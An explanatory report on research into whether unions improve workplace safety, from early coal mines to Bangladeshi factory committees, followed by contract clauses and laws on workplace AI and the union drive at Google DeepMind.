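One way to deal with these problems is to follow the same workplaces as they gain or lose unions. American coal mining in the early twentieth century suits this method well because the United Mine Workers won and lost many mines. *The Effect of Unionization on Productivity* (Boal 2017) followed West Virginia mines from 1897 to 1928, and most of them changed union status at least once.

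In the study of about 500 mines that put a price on safer work, Boal also found that the union reduced deaths. The union had little effect on how hard the men worked, so although mines where men worked more slowly had fewer deaths, most of the improvement must have come from something else. Possible explanations are better roof support, closer supervision and a committee that could complain about gas.

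In the West Virginia mines, the union made little difference to productivity before 1914 but lowered it by 5 to 10 percent after that. Safer methods may account for some of that drop. However, productivity did not recover when mines later lost the union, so rules that depended on the union to enforce them can't easily explain all of it.

*The Effect of Unionism on Accidents in U.S. Coal Mining, 1897-1929* (Boal 2009) also covers this period. Morantz groups it with two studies by Fishback and concludes that early unions did not make mining more dangerous and may have made it safer. Fishback also found that most state mining laws of the time had no measurable effect on accidents. The union may therefore have saved more lives through its work at the mines than through most of the laws it campaigned for.

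### Coal mines since 1993

Morantz studied 2,645 underground mines that produced bituminous (soft) coal between 1993 and 2010. The mine inspectorate had not kept its old records of which mines were unionized, so she combined its injury reports with union data from the Department of Energy. Union mines were larger and older than nonunion mines and much more likely to use longwall machines, which shear coal from a long face. She adjusted for these differences and for each mine's productivity, district, and recent injuries and penalties.

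She then sorted injuries by how hard they are to leave out of the records, with deaths the hardest. With help from a doctor, she defined a group of "traumatic" injuries, such as amputations, fractures, burns and deep cuts, whose effects anyone can see. The rest included strains and other damage that builds up over time, whose diagnosis often depends on what the patient reports.

These are the differences she estimated between union and nonunion mines, per hour worked:

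| | All mines | Largest quarter of mines | Mines that changed union status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraumatic injuries | 35% more | 25% more | 38% more |
| All injuries | 15% more | no difference | 21% more |
| Traumatic injuries | 24% fewer | 30% fewer | 10% fewer (could be chance) |
| Deaths | 65% fewer | 69% fewer | 62% fewer |

The figures for traumatic injuries and deaths in all mines are each the middle of a range. Morantz's results are consistent with 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths in union mines. The range for deaths is wide because there were only 353 deaths in eighteen years, 75 in union mines and 278 in nonunion mines.

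Compared with other mines, union mines had fewer deaths and amputations, which are the hardest outcomes to hide, but more strains, which are the easiest. Fuller reporting in union mines would produce this pattern. If union mines had simply been more dangerous, they should have had more deaths and amputations too. If they had been safer but reported injuries in the same way as other mines, they should also have had fewer strains.

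The difference in reporting would have to be large, though. If union mines really had 24 percent fewer injuries of every kind, they would have to record nontraumatic injuries about 1.8 times as completely as nonunion mines to show 35 percent more of them. For example, union mines might record 80 percent of these injuries and nonunion mines 45 percent. Age may explain some of the gap, since the typical union miner in 2010 was 51 and the typical nonunion miner was about 45, and older men may strain their backs more easily.

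Morantz's study shows a strong association but cannot prove that unions caused it. She had no data on the miners' experience or pay at each mine, or on how dangerous the rock was. Union miners may have been more experienced, which could have prevented some deaths regardless of what the union did. But if dangerous mines were more likely to unionize, the true benefit would be larger than her estimate.

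Comparing each mine with itself would solve part of this problem, but only 6.2 percent of the mines changed union status during the period. More than half of these also had a major disruption around the same time, such as a new owner or a sudden drop of more than 50 percent in production. Morantz therefore considers the last column of the table unreliable. Even so, the difference in deaths remained in these mines, while the difference in traumatic injuries mostly disappeared. In a version that used confidential data on geology and mining methods, the difference in traumatic injuries disappeared completely, and there were too few deaths to estimate an effect on them.

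The results by mine size and period give some clues about how unions might have saved lives. In the smaller half of mines, the union made no clear difference to traumatic injuries, possibly because these mines had too few members to run an active committee or accompany every inspector. The reduction in traumatic injuries was also small in 1993–98, then grew to about 30 percent.

Union mines may have been safer partly because federal inspectors spent more time in them and proposed higher fines there. But that difference was greatest in small mines, while the safety benefit was greatest in large ones, so extra enforcement probably isn't the main explanation. Morantz favors an explanation based on the union's safety committees, which it began to train systematically only in the 1980s. In the 1970s it was fighting bitter strikes, including 414 at soft-coal mines in 1978 alone. A union official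 told her that it "can take a generation to institutionalize a robust safety culture." Her data fit this explanation, but she did not test it because she did not measure how well each mine's committee worked.

### Elections decided by a few votes

American unions usually gain the right to bargain through an election run by the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency. If a majority of voters choose the union, the agency certifies it and the employer must negotiate with it. Economists can use these elections as something close to an experiment on the effects of unions.

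Economists can estimate a union's effect by comparing plants where it barely won an election with plants where it barely lost, a method called regression discontinuity design. Suppose 100 workers vote at each of two plants, and the union gets 51 votes at one and 49 at the other. Two people changing their minds would have reversed either result, so the plants are probably about equally dangerous and their workers about equally keen on a union, but only one plant gets one. If plants with narrow wins later differ from plants with narrow losses, the union is the likely cause. This method measures the effect of a union that about half the workers wanted, which may be smaller than the effect of a more popular one.

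Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, applied this method to 31,052 private workplaces that held their first union election between 1985 and 2009. They matched each workplace to inspection records from OSHA and the states that run their own programs.

A narrow union win led to about seven more inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, compared with an average of 30. It also led to about two more violations a year per 100 workplaces and $139 more in penalties a year per workplace, although the statistical evidence for the increase in penalties was weaker. The share of inspections that a union representative attended rose by about seven percentage points. Sojourner and Yang counted workplaces with no inspections as zero, and they estimate that the rise would have been about 27 points if inspectors had visited every workplace.

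All of the extra inspections followed complaints. Unions had no effect on the inspections that OSHA schedules centrally without regard to whether a workplace has a union. This supports the method, because an increase in scheduled inspections would have suggested that the two groups of workplaces differed in some other way. The union made a difference because workers who had one made more use of their legal right to call an inspector and walk around with one, a right that workers without a union also had. The extra complaints do not seem to have been frivolous, since inspectors were just as likely to find a violation in workplaces where the union had won.

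The method failed one test. If chance decides close elections, the number of elections should change smoothly as the union's vote share crosses 50 percent. Sojourner and Yang instead found a sharp break there. Employers and unions can dispute the count after a close vote, so the side with better lawyers may have reversed some results. If so, workplaces where the union narrowly won might not be comparable to those where it narrowly lost.

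To address this, Sojourner and Yang compared the workplaces' records before the elections and found no clear difference between the two groups in inspections, violations, penalties or industry risk. They also adjusted for each workplace's earlier record, and got similar results when they left out the closest elections. These checks make a serious error unlikely, though they could miss a difference that had not yet appeared in OSHA's files. The study is still the best evidence that American unions increase enforcement of safety law.

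Sojourner and Yang's evidence about injuries is much weaker. They found no clear effect, but OSHA's database contains fewer than half of all workplace deaths, and they put little weight on this result. *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) also compared close elections but used better injury data. It found no detectable effect on the average rate of recorded accidents. At the safer end of the range, below two cases a year per 100 full-time workers, rates were lower where the union had won. This was clearest in manufacturing and in workplaces where the union represented more people. The results were inconclusive for workplaces with high accident rates, where a reduction would matter most.

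A modest increase in inspections might not change the average injury rate by much. At 30 inspections a year for every 1,000 workplaces, an inspector visits each one about once in 33 years. With seven more, the gap falls to 27 years. (The true gaps are somewhat shorter, because the data include workplaces that had closed.)

Reporting bias could also hide a real improvement. If a new union prevented one injury in ten, but members began reporting 78 percent of their injuries instead of 70 percent, the recorded rate would stay almost the same.

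Comparing narrow union wins with narrow losses may also miss a benefit that both groups share. In their 2017 paper, Li and colleagues found that the rate of accidents serious enough to keep workers from their usual jobs fell after union elections, whichever side won. An employer who nearly lost a vote has good reason to fix whatever had angered workers. Inspectors responding to complaints before the vote may also have made employers fix hazards. If so, some of the benefit comes from workers' ability to organize. But the study had no comparison group of plants without elections, so other changes at the plants could explain the fall.

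A union may also protect its members in ways that do not help people living near a plant. Schauf and Schoonjans (2022), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, used close union elections to study toxic waste at American plants from 1991 to 2020. They found that after a union won, plants recycled, treated and burned less of their waste for energy on site. Handling waste in these ways is dangerous for workers, but it can prevent harm to people outside the plant.

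### Right-to-work laws

About half of American states have "right-to-work" laws, which bar union contracts from requiring every worker the union represents to pay it fees. Workers can then benefit from the union without paying, which leaves it with less money. If unions make work safer, workplace deaths should rise in states that pass these laws.

In 2018 Zoorob estimated that each percentage point of union membership lost through right-to-work laws raised the rate of workplace deaths by about 5 percent, and that the laws had increased deaths by 14 percent overall. Union membership in Wisconsin fell from about 18 percent of workers in 2000 to about 8 percent in 2016. According to his model, a fall of that size would raise the death rate from about 3.5 to 5 per 100,000 workers.

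An increase of 14 percent is hard to believe. *Right-to-Work revisited* estimates that the recent laws lowered the share of workers in unions by only two or three percentage points. Suppose that 2.5 percent of a state's workers lose their union and nothing changes for anyone else. For deaths in the whole state to rise by 14 percent, these workers' death rate would have to rise from the average to nearly seven times the average. Even in the coal mines Morantz studied, the nonunion death rate was only about three times the union rate. If these workers' death rate tripled, the state's deaths would rise by about 5 percent. The increase could be larger if weaker unions also did less for their remaining members, or if the workers who lost their unions had unusually dangerous jobs.

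Zang, Hu and Wang (2024), in *Revisiting the Occupational Health Impact of the Right-to-Work Laws*, raised a different objection. A state that passes such a law may be becoming more conservative and may weaken other protections at the same time. They compared the six states that adopted the laws between 2001 and 2017 with 23 states that never did. With a method like Zoorob's, they also found about 15 percent more deaths. They then used a newer method, which uses the states without the laws to predict how many deaths each of the six would have had without one. This gave a similar increase, but with so much more uncertainty that it could easily have been chance.

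Zang and colleagues concluded that right-to-work laws had no effect on deaths. Bartram (2025) objects in *Evaluating the workplace fatalities impact of "right-to-work" laws* that their own estimate points to an increase, possibly a larger one than Zoorob found. He argues that tests of statistical significance do not apply here because the data were not a random sample.

Bartram is right that a result that could be due to chance does not prove the laws had no effect. But even with complete data on every state, nobody would know how many people would have died in these six states without the laws, and that is the main uncertainty. The laws may have increased deaths, but the evidence does not establish that they did.

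Some of this research repeats the pattern from the coal mines. Dodds (2023), in an undergraduate thesis, estimated that the laws raised the death rate by about 5 percent and lowered the rate of reported injuries and illnesses by about 6 percent. *RTW and Workplace Injuries*, an undated paper, found more deaths and about 14 percent fewer reported injuries that required time off work. Both changes would follow if weaker unions made work more dangerous and workers less willing to report injuries. But all these studies depend on the same few states, so they do not confirm each other as much as separate experiments would.

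### An experiment with safety committees

The best evidence on safety committees comes from Bangladesh. After the Rana Plaza collapse in 2013, the government required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners had resisted the rule because they saw it as a step toward collective bargaining, and the government did little to enforce it. The clothing brands in the Alliance, a scheme they had set up without unions, then decided to enforce the rule on their own suppliers.

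Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with the Alliance's 29 brands to test the program in an experiment covering 84 factories and nearly 92,000 workers in 2017 and 2018. Boudreau randomly chose 41 factories to start the program at once, while the other 43 waited until the study ended. Because the choice was random, later differences between the groups are good evidence of the program's effects. The Alliance helped fund the study but had no right to review or block the results.

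All but one of the factories already had a committee on paper. Only 15 percent of these committees had ever checked their factory for risks, and 10 percent had never met. At one factory, the committee consisted entirely of managers.

In the chosen factories, the Alliance gave two days of training to two workers and two managers from each committee. The committee then wrote a schedule of the activities the law required, and for six months it had to send the Alliance proof of each one within a few days. The Alliance checked by phone, email and visits. A factory that repeatedly failed to comply could lose all the Alliance's brands as customers. The Alliance suspended 179 factories for various failures while it operated.

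The committees in the program became more active. About five months after the study began, 56 percent of them had checked their factory for risks, compared with 15 percent of the others. Those in the program also met about 50 percent more often. But many still did not do everything the law required, and Boudreau's team found that a few factories had falsified their records.

Boudreau measured safety in three ways, chosen because they differ in how much they depend on workers' willingness to report injuries:

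| Measure | Difference in factories with the program |
|---|---|
| Index of safety conditions and awareness | 0.15 standard deviations better |
| Daily visits to the factory clinic | 15–16% lower |
| Injuries in the official register | 25% higher (could be chance) |

A standard deviation measures how much results typically vary, and Boudreau describes the improvement in the index as small. Most of the improvement was in the part of the index based on trained assessors' inspection of the factory floor. Workers in the program's factories were somewhat more likely to use machines with proper guards and to wear protective equipment, although the differences on single items could have been due to chance. The result from the clinic records is less certain because they covered only 62 factories. The increase in registered injuries came entirely from minor ones, which suggests better reporting, as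 in the American coal mines.

No workers died at the 84 factories during the study, so it cannot show whether committees prevent deaths. The program did not speed up the expensive repairs that make a building less likely to burn or collapse. Committees seem to have helped with problems that a factory could fix cheaply, such as a missing guard on a sewing machine.

Boudreau found that the committees had no clear effect on wages, employment or the prices factories charged. Output per hour did not clearly change either, and a drop of more than about 3 percent is unlikely. This is evidence against the owners' fear that committees would hurt their business, at least over the months Boudreau observed.

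The committees probably worked mainly by passing on information. Their minutes became longer and contained more decisions. Workers also seemed to report more safety concerns, although this result was imprecise. Boudreau found little sign that workers had gained bargaining power. Workers on the committees did not say they participated more in meetings, so managers may have done much of the extra talking.

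The experiment tested the whole program, including the Alliance's monitoring and training, not just a committee. Managers who expected a visit from their customers' representatives may have taken more care whatever the committee did. Boudreau checked whether the training or the written schedule explained the results and found no evidence that they did. But nobody has tested whether the same committees would have improved safety without powerful customers watching.

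The program did much less in badly managed factories. Boudreau divided the factories by how often managers had met with workers about production before the study began, a rough measure of how well they were run. In the better-managed half, compliance with the committee law rose by 0.42 standard deviations and the safety index by 0.24. In the other half, they rose by only 0.12 and 0.05, and both increases could have been chance. The difference between the halves was clear for compliance but could have been chance for safety, since each half had only about 40 factories.

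About five months later, after the intensive monitoring had ended, factories in the program were still following the committee law better than the others. They still scored higher on safety, but the difference was now small enough to be due to chance. Workers in the better-managed factories had become more satisfied with their jobs.

Workers in the badly managed factories became less satisfied during the monitoring, but their satisfaction had recovered by the last visit. Boudreau lacked the data to explain the drop, but suggests that the committee may have shown these workers that their employer was unwilling or unable to cooperate with them.

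## What have unions won over the use of AI at work?

By late 2026, unions in journalism, film, health care, ports and universities had won contract clauses that restrict how employers use AI. Most of these clauses protect jobs or pay. The clauses most closely related to safety are in hospitals, where a software error could hurt a patient. American warehouse laws, which cover the quotas that software enforces, deal most directly with injuries to workers.

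The clauses cover few workers. Unions represented about 16.5 million American workers in 2025, or 11.2 percent, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). The share was about 36 percent in education and library jobs but only 4.4 percent in computer occupations.

Many union contracts also have no AI provisions. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, told Axios in July 2026 that 85 to 90 of its contracts had explicit AI provisions. Aspen Digital, a technology policy program, puts the union's total at 283 contracts, so about three in ten cover AI. In May 2025, the union's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* put the number of such contracts at just over three dozen.

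### How journalists enforced a notice clause

The news company Politico signed its first contract with the NewsGuild in 2024. Under the contract, the company must give the union 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially change journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. A human must also oversee any AI used in newsgathering.

That year Politico launched two AI tools without giving notice. One posted live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the home page. The other wrote 500-word policy reports for subscribers. No editor checked the output of either tool.

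In August 2024 the union filed grievances, formal complaints that an employer has broken the contract. Management did not resolve them, so the union took the case to an arbitrator, a private judge whose rulings both sides have agreed to accept. The arbitrator found factual errors in both tools' output and ruled in November 2025 that Politico had broken its promises on notice, bargaining and human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) announced that neither tool would be available again.

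The process took 21 months, which is a long time when a tool is publishing errors. Aspen Digital reports that Politico instead called the shutdown a "business decision," said newer technology had replaced the tools, and planned to develop others. Even if that is true, Politico now knows that an arbitrator will enforce the clause against its next tool.

The clause does not give the journalists a veto, because an employer can bargain in good faith and still fail to reach an agreement. The same is true of the contract at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, where management must notify the union and negotiate before it deploys new AI tools.

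### Consent and pay in Hollywood

Film and television writers won their first AI terms in 2023, after a 148-day strike. Studios cannot require a writer to use AI, and they cannot use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a rule that studios must get an actor's consent to use their digital replica and must pay for its use.

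The writers' agreement did not settle whether studios could use scripts to train AI models (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026). The Writers Guild of America (WGA) returned to this question in a new contract that runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The contract keeps the 2023 protections and, according to the WGA's summary, requires a company to give written notice if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates new material. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including payment for the writers, but the new terms do not guarantee payment or let the guild block the license.

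All these terms concern credit, pay and control over a person's work or likeness. They matter a great deal to writers and actors, but they do not make film sets safer.

### Human judgment in hospitals

Nurses have made the strongest safety case for AI clauses. In a 2024 survey of 2,300 members of National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, 48 percent said automated reports often did not match their own assessments, and 29 percent said they could not override the software, according to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. The union ran the survey while campaigning on the issue, and nurses who disliked the software may have been more likely to answer. The finding about overrides is still worrying, because a nurse who sees that a warning system has missed a sick patient needs to be able to act.

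The union says its 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in North Carolina bars the hospital from using AI without union approval. If the clause works as the union describes, it is much stronger than Politico's. Nurses at a Northwell hospital on Long Island won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it. Kane, the director of the New York State Nurses Association, calls this a first for nurses' contracts in the state.

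The largest health care agreement is weaker. It covers about 62,000 workers at Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit health insurer and hospital system. Kaiser and the Alliance of Health Care Unions agreed in August 2025 that AI should complement clinical judgment "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate" (*AI and Technology*, 2025). The phrase "as appropriate" leaves open who decides when it is appropriate for a nurse to intervene.

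*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the two sides reached these terms. The unions wanted a role from the start, when managers first decide which problem a new tool should solve. Management objected that such decisions are often confidential and that different parts of the organization make them. The two sides compromised on a task force of five union and five management members, which shares information and makes recommendations. More than 3,500 existing teams of managers and frontline workers will also suggest uses for AI.

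Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark but acknowledge that its statement of values sets no clear, enforceable limits. They are not entirely detached observers, since Kochan had presented both sides with a plan for involving workers before the talks. Still, the AI terms survived two strikes over pay and the collapse of national bargaining at Kaiser, and in March 2026 the parties attached them to each local contract.

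There is little evidence so far on whether any of these clauses has made patients or workers safer. Kochan and colleagues studied the negotiations, and Kaiser's task force still has to work out how to evaluate the results. Most other accounts come from unions or news reports, which describe what a clause requires or how a dispute ended. None of them compares injuries or medical errors in workplaces with and without a clause.

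Such a study would have to allow for reporting bias, because nurses with a right to challenge the software would probably report more of its mistakes.

### Limits on replacing workers

Some contracts address job losses. Under its contract, *The New Republic* magazine cannot use generative AI as the primary tool for creating editorial work, or use AI to lay off union members, fill vacant positions or reduce pay. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University bars layoffs in union-represented positions "as a direct result" of using generative AI, according to a guide from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT (2026)). The word "direct" could matter in a dispute, because a university that adopts AI while cutting its budget can attribute layoffs to the budget cuts.

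Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts won a clearer limit in their six-year contract of 2025, after a three-day strike in October 2024. It bars fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those with no human involvement, according to Supply Chain Dive (2025). Ports got more freedom to introduce other technology, such as semi-automated cranes. In return, they must hire workers when they do, according to an anonymous source quoted by Fortune (2025) before the union ratified the deal.

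The port terms protect jobs, but they could sometimes work against safety. A crane with nobody on board cannot injure its operator, much as automatic couplers protected brakemen. But automation can also create new dangers for the remaining workers, so its effect on injuries is hard to predict.

An employer can contest whether an AI clause applies, as a dispute at Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, shows. About 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and another hospital system, Mount Sinai, ratified contracts with AI protections in February 2026, after a strike that began on January 12 (Fortune, 2026). Montefiore agreed to meet with the union to avoid harm if AI reduced staffing or interfered with patient care.

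The hospital then replaced twelve nurses with an outside company, Datavant. The nurses had read patients' charts and argued with insurers that refused to pay for treatment. The union says Datavant relies heavily on AI and that Montefiore broke the contract by not meeting about the change. Hughes (2026) reports in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* that the hospital denies using AI itself. Its executives say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the clause may not apply.

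If an arbitrator accepts this argument, other employers could avoid similar clauses by outsourcing the work. Pennsylvania's miners had a similar problem when a court ruled that their safety law did not cover tunnels. A clause that covered contractors and any automated system, whatever its maker called it, would be harder to avoid.

The Montefiore case also involves patients' safety. According to NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), the nurses fear that software will drop complicated cases and that an insurer will therefore never approve a needed operation. One nurse, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, asked the hospital to keep a licensed nurse on the final review. The union has not shown that any patient has been harmed.

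### What employers have refused

Many employers do not want enforceable terms. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the university rejected a union's proposed AI clause. The memo keeps the university's right to use AI at its "sole discretion" and lets the union raise concerns at a committee. The New York Times agreed to a joint AI committee with its technology staff after their eight-day strike. But CJR, a journalism magazine, reported that in April 2026 the Times rejected or changed most of the AI proposals from its journalists' union, including one requiring human oversight.

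A committee is much easier for an employer to accept because it need not change anything. If an AI committee has no right to delay a tool and nobody outside checks its work, it could be as inactive as most safety committees were in the Bangladeshi factories Boudreau studied before the clothing brands intervened.

Strikes have not always overcome this resistance. Journalists at ProPublica, an investigative news organization, walked out for 24 hours after more than two years of talks without a contract. They wanted the contract to ban layoffs caused by AI, according to the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*. Public-sector unions in Ontario have also proposed AI clauses in contract talks, but Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes an arbitration ruling there as a sign of employers' resistance.

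### What European law adds

European unions can often start from a legal right. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies, presents case studies of finance workers in Ireland, communication workers in Italy and public employees in Pennsylvania in *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers*. It found that all three unions could build on existing labor law or older agreements about technology. The Italian union could not stop its employers from introducing AI, but it gained a role in overseeing it. The unions were less prepared for large job losses, and their leaders relied on outside experts for technical help.

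Germany gives workers the strongest power over monitoring. Employees in a German workplace can elect a works council, which represents all of them whether or not they belong to a union. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behavior or performance. If they cannot agree, the decision goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The council can delay a system and demand changes, but it may not be able to block it permanently.

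This power depends on the employer being able to monitor people. In 2024 a Hamburg labor court ruled against a works council that wanted to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts through a web browser, so the company could not see what they did there.

By comparison, Kaiser's contract only requires the employer to tell the union about new AI that monitors productivity or performance. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief that the Economic Policy Institute wrote with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, lists limits on surveillance among the protections American unions have already won.

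The European Union's AI Act also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system on them. High-risk systems include those used to hire people, assign tasks based on their behavior or evaluate their performance. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027. Since February 2025, the act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

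Spain's Riders Law of 2021 went further on information by giving workers' representatives a right to know the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires companies that assign work through an app, such as food delivery firms, to have a human make any decision to close a worker's account. They must also assess the risks that their software poses to employees' health and must not use it to put undue pressure on them, since a courier who will lose work for being late has a reason to run a red light. The directive is one of the few AI rules aimed directly at workers' physical safety.

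### Bills in the American states

American workers without a union depend mostly on state law. An Illinois law passed in 2024 and in force since January 2026 requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. It also bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

California's unions backed a 2025 bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, that would have barred employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that it was too broad and would require notices even for harmless tools. He had also vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human safety operator in heavy self-driving trucks. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, had campaigned for those bills to protect both safety and jobs.

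The AFL-CIO's technology institute supports similar federal bills, including the No Robot Bosses Act and the Stop Spying Bosses Act. But Congress has made little progress on them, according to Axios.

### Software that sets the pace

In many warehouses, a scanner records each item a worker picks or packs. Software compares the count with a target and alerts a manager if the worker falls behind or stops scanning for too long. Workers trying to keep up may twist their backs instead of moving their feet, lift a heavy box without help or skip a break. Coal miners paid by the ton took similar shortcuts, but they earned more by hurrying.

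Most of the evidence concerns Amazon. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. The report also described internal Amazon studies that linked faster work to more injuries. Amazon rejected the report's conclusions and said one of those studies was flawed. The comparison with other companies could also reflect reporting bias, because a large company under public scrutiny may record more of its injuries than a small one does.

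Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. They found about 40 percent fewer severe injuries in the robotic warehouses but about 77 percent more minor ones. Robots take over some of the heaviest work, but the people beside them may have to repeat the same few movements much faster. The results fit the view that the pace of work causes injuries, though they do not separate the effect of the software's targets from that of the robots.

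California passed the first law on warehouse quotas in 2021, and New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon followed. California's law requires large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of every quota. It bars quotas that would prevent workers from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety laws. Workers can also ask for their own speed data, which they can use to challenge a target. Minnesota's law also requires the state to investigate a warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30 percent above the industry average.

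These laws do not set a maximum speed. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it did not use fixed quotas. The state was willing to enforce the law, but a company can comply with the notice rule without slowing anyone down. Minnesota's approach may work better because it responds to injuries, although it also gives employers a reason to record fewer of them.

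### What unions disagree about

The AFL-CIO's AI principles, published in October 2025, call for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, more transparency, and a role for workers in developing the technology. The Economic Policy Institute's brief similarly recommends the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions. These proposals would help unions bargain over AI without setting in advance how much of it employers should use.

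Member unions disagree more about the technology itself. National Nurses United is more critical than most, according to *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The union accepts that AI might help nurses but opposes most of the ways hospitals have used it so far. It wants laws that limit the number of patients per nurse, because it sees AI as a way for hospitals to avoid hiring. Many other unions accept the technology and ask for a say in how employers introduce it.

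Construction unions have a direct interest in AI's growth because building data centers employs many electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers. These unions have lobbied for the projects. An electricians' union can support a data center and still want limits on how employers monitor its members. But it is unlikely to join a campaign to slow the whole AI industry, because its members would lose work.

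## Can employees of AI companies use the same leverage?

Employees of AI companies have changed their employers' policies before, but the biggest gain did not last. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let its contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The promise was not part of a union contract, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, withdrew it in February 2025. Staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, are now seeking union recognition in London.

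### Why AI staff might be powerful

Supporters of organizing think AI researchers have two advantages that skilled miners once had. Miners knew about gas or a bad roof before any inspector did, and they could stop coal production by striking. AI researchers test a model before regulators or the public see it, and few other people can do their jobs. *Why the AI Race Hinges on Elite Talent* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, says this scarcity is changing how companies hire and keep staff. Obsolete's May 2026 essay *AI worker power is near its peak* calls these employees irreplaceable for now and says they can command billion-dollar pay packages.

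Tech workers had this kind of power for decades with almost no unions. Doctorow (2026), in *JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine's "Against Tech Oligarchy"*, explains that each engineer was very valuable to the employer. But a researcher who can negotiate a large salary alone usually cannot get the company to end a contract with an army, because the company can let the researcher leave and keep the contract.

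Some employees have left anyway. Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, resigned in September 2026 over the risk that an AI able to improve itself could lead to human extinction. *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (Yglesias, 2026) reports that the resignation became national news. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind the next month over its military contracts. A resignation can draw attention to a danger, but it also removes a worried person from the company.

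### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The DeepMind employees object mainly to Google's agreements with the US and Israeli militaries. In spring 2026, those who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98 percent to seek recognition, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Recognition would give the union the right to bargain with Google on their behalf. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize." Because only union members voted, the result doesn't show how many of their colleagues agreed.

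On May 19 DeepMind declined to recognize the CWU and a second union, Unite, but offered to talk through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. This opened a 20-working-day period for talks, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can require an employer to recognize a union.

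The unions applied on November 12, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report. They asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result the company would have to respect. John Chadfield of the CWU said managers had treated the earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise." Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, replied that the company had acted in good faith and had listened to staff both for and against a union.

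WIRED reports that the union would represent roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200, which may be the whole London office. It is a sympathetic account based partly on interviews with two anonymous organizers.

On December 1, the ballot still had no date, and Steinhorn wrote that it would happen "soon." Another case gives a rough guide to the timing. The committee received an application concerning security guards and receptionists on July 23 and decided on August 21 whether to accept it, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026). If DeepMind's case takes as long, the decision on acceptance will come around December 11, and the ballot will come later.

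The employees want an independent body to oversee ethics and a right of "moral refusal," which would let them decline certain projects. Organizers told Steinhorn that they want to be able to withhold work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or carry out surveillance. They also intend to demand that Google give up the military contracts.

Google has defended this work. In April a spokeswoman said the company supported a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight." The statement does not specify how much oversight is appropriate. Liguori resigned partly because she thought the contracts did not require enough oversight.

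Even if the unions win the ballot, Google will not have to discuss most of these demands. British law obliges an employer that loses such a case to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and the unions' request in May covered only those three subjects, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). According to Steinhorn, management now argues that staff cannot bargain over which contracts or technologies they work on. Management is right that the law does not require such bargaining. The two sides could still agree to it, but the unions would need to persuade or pressure Google.

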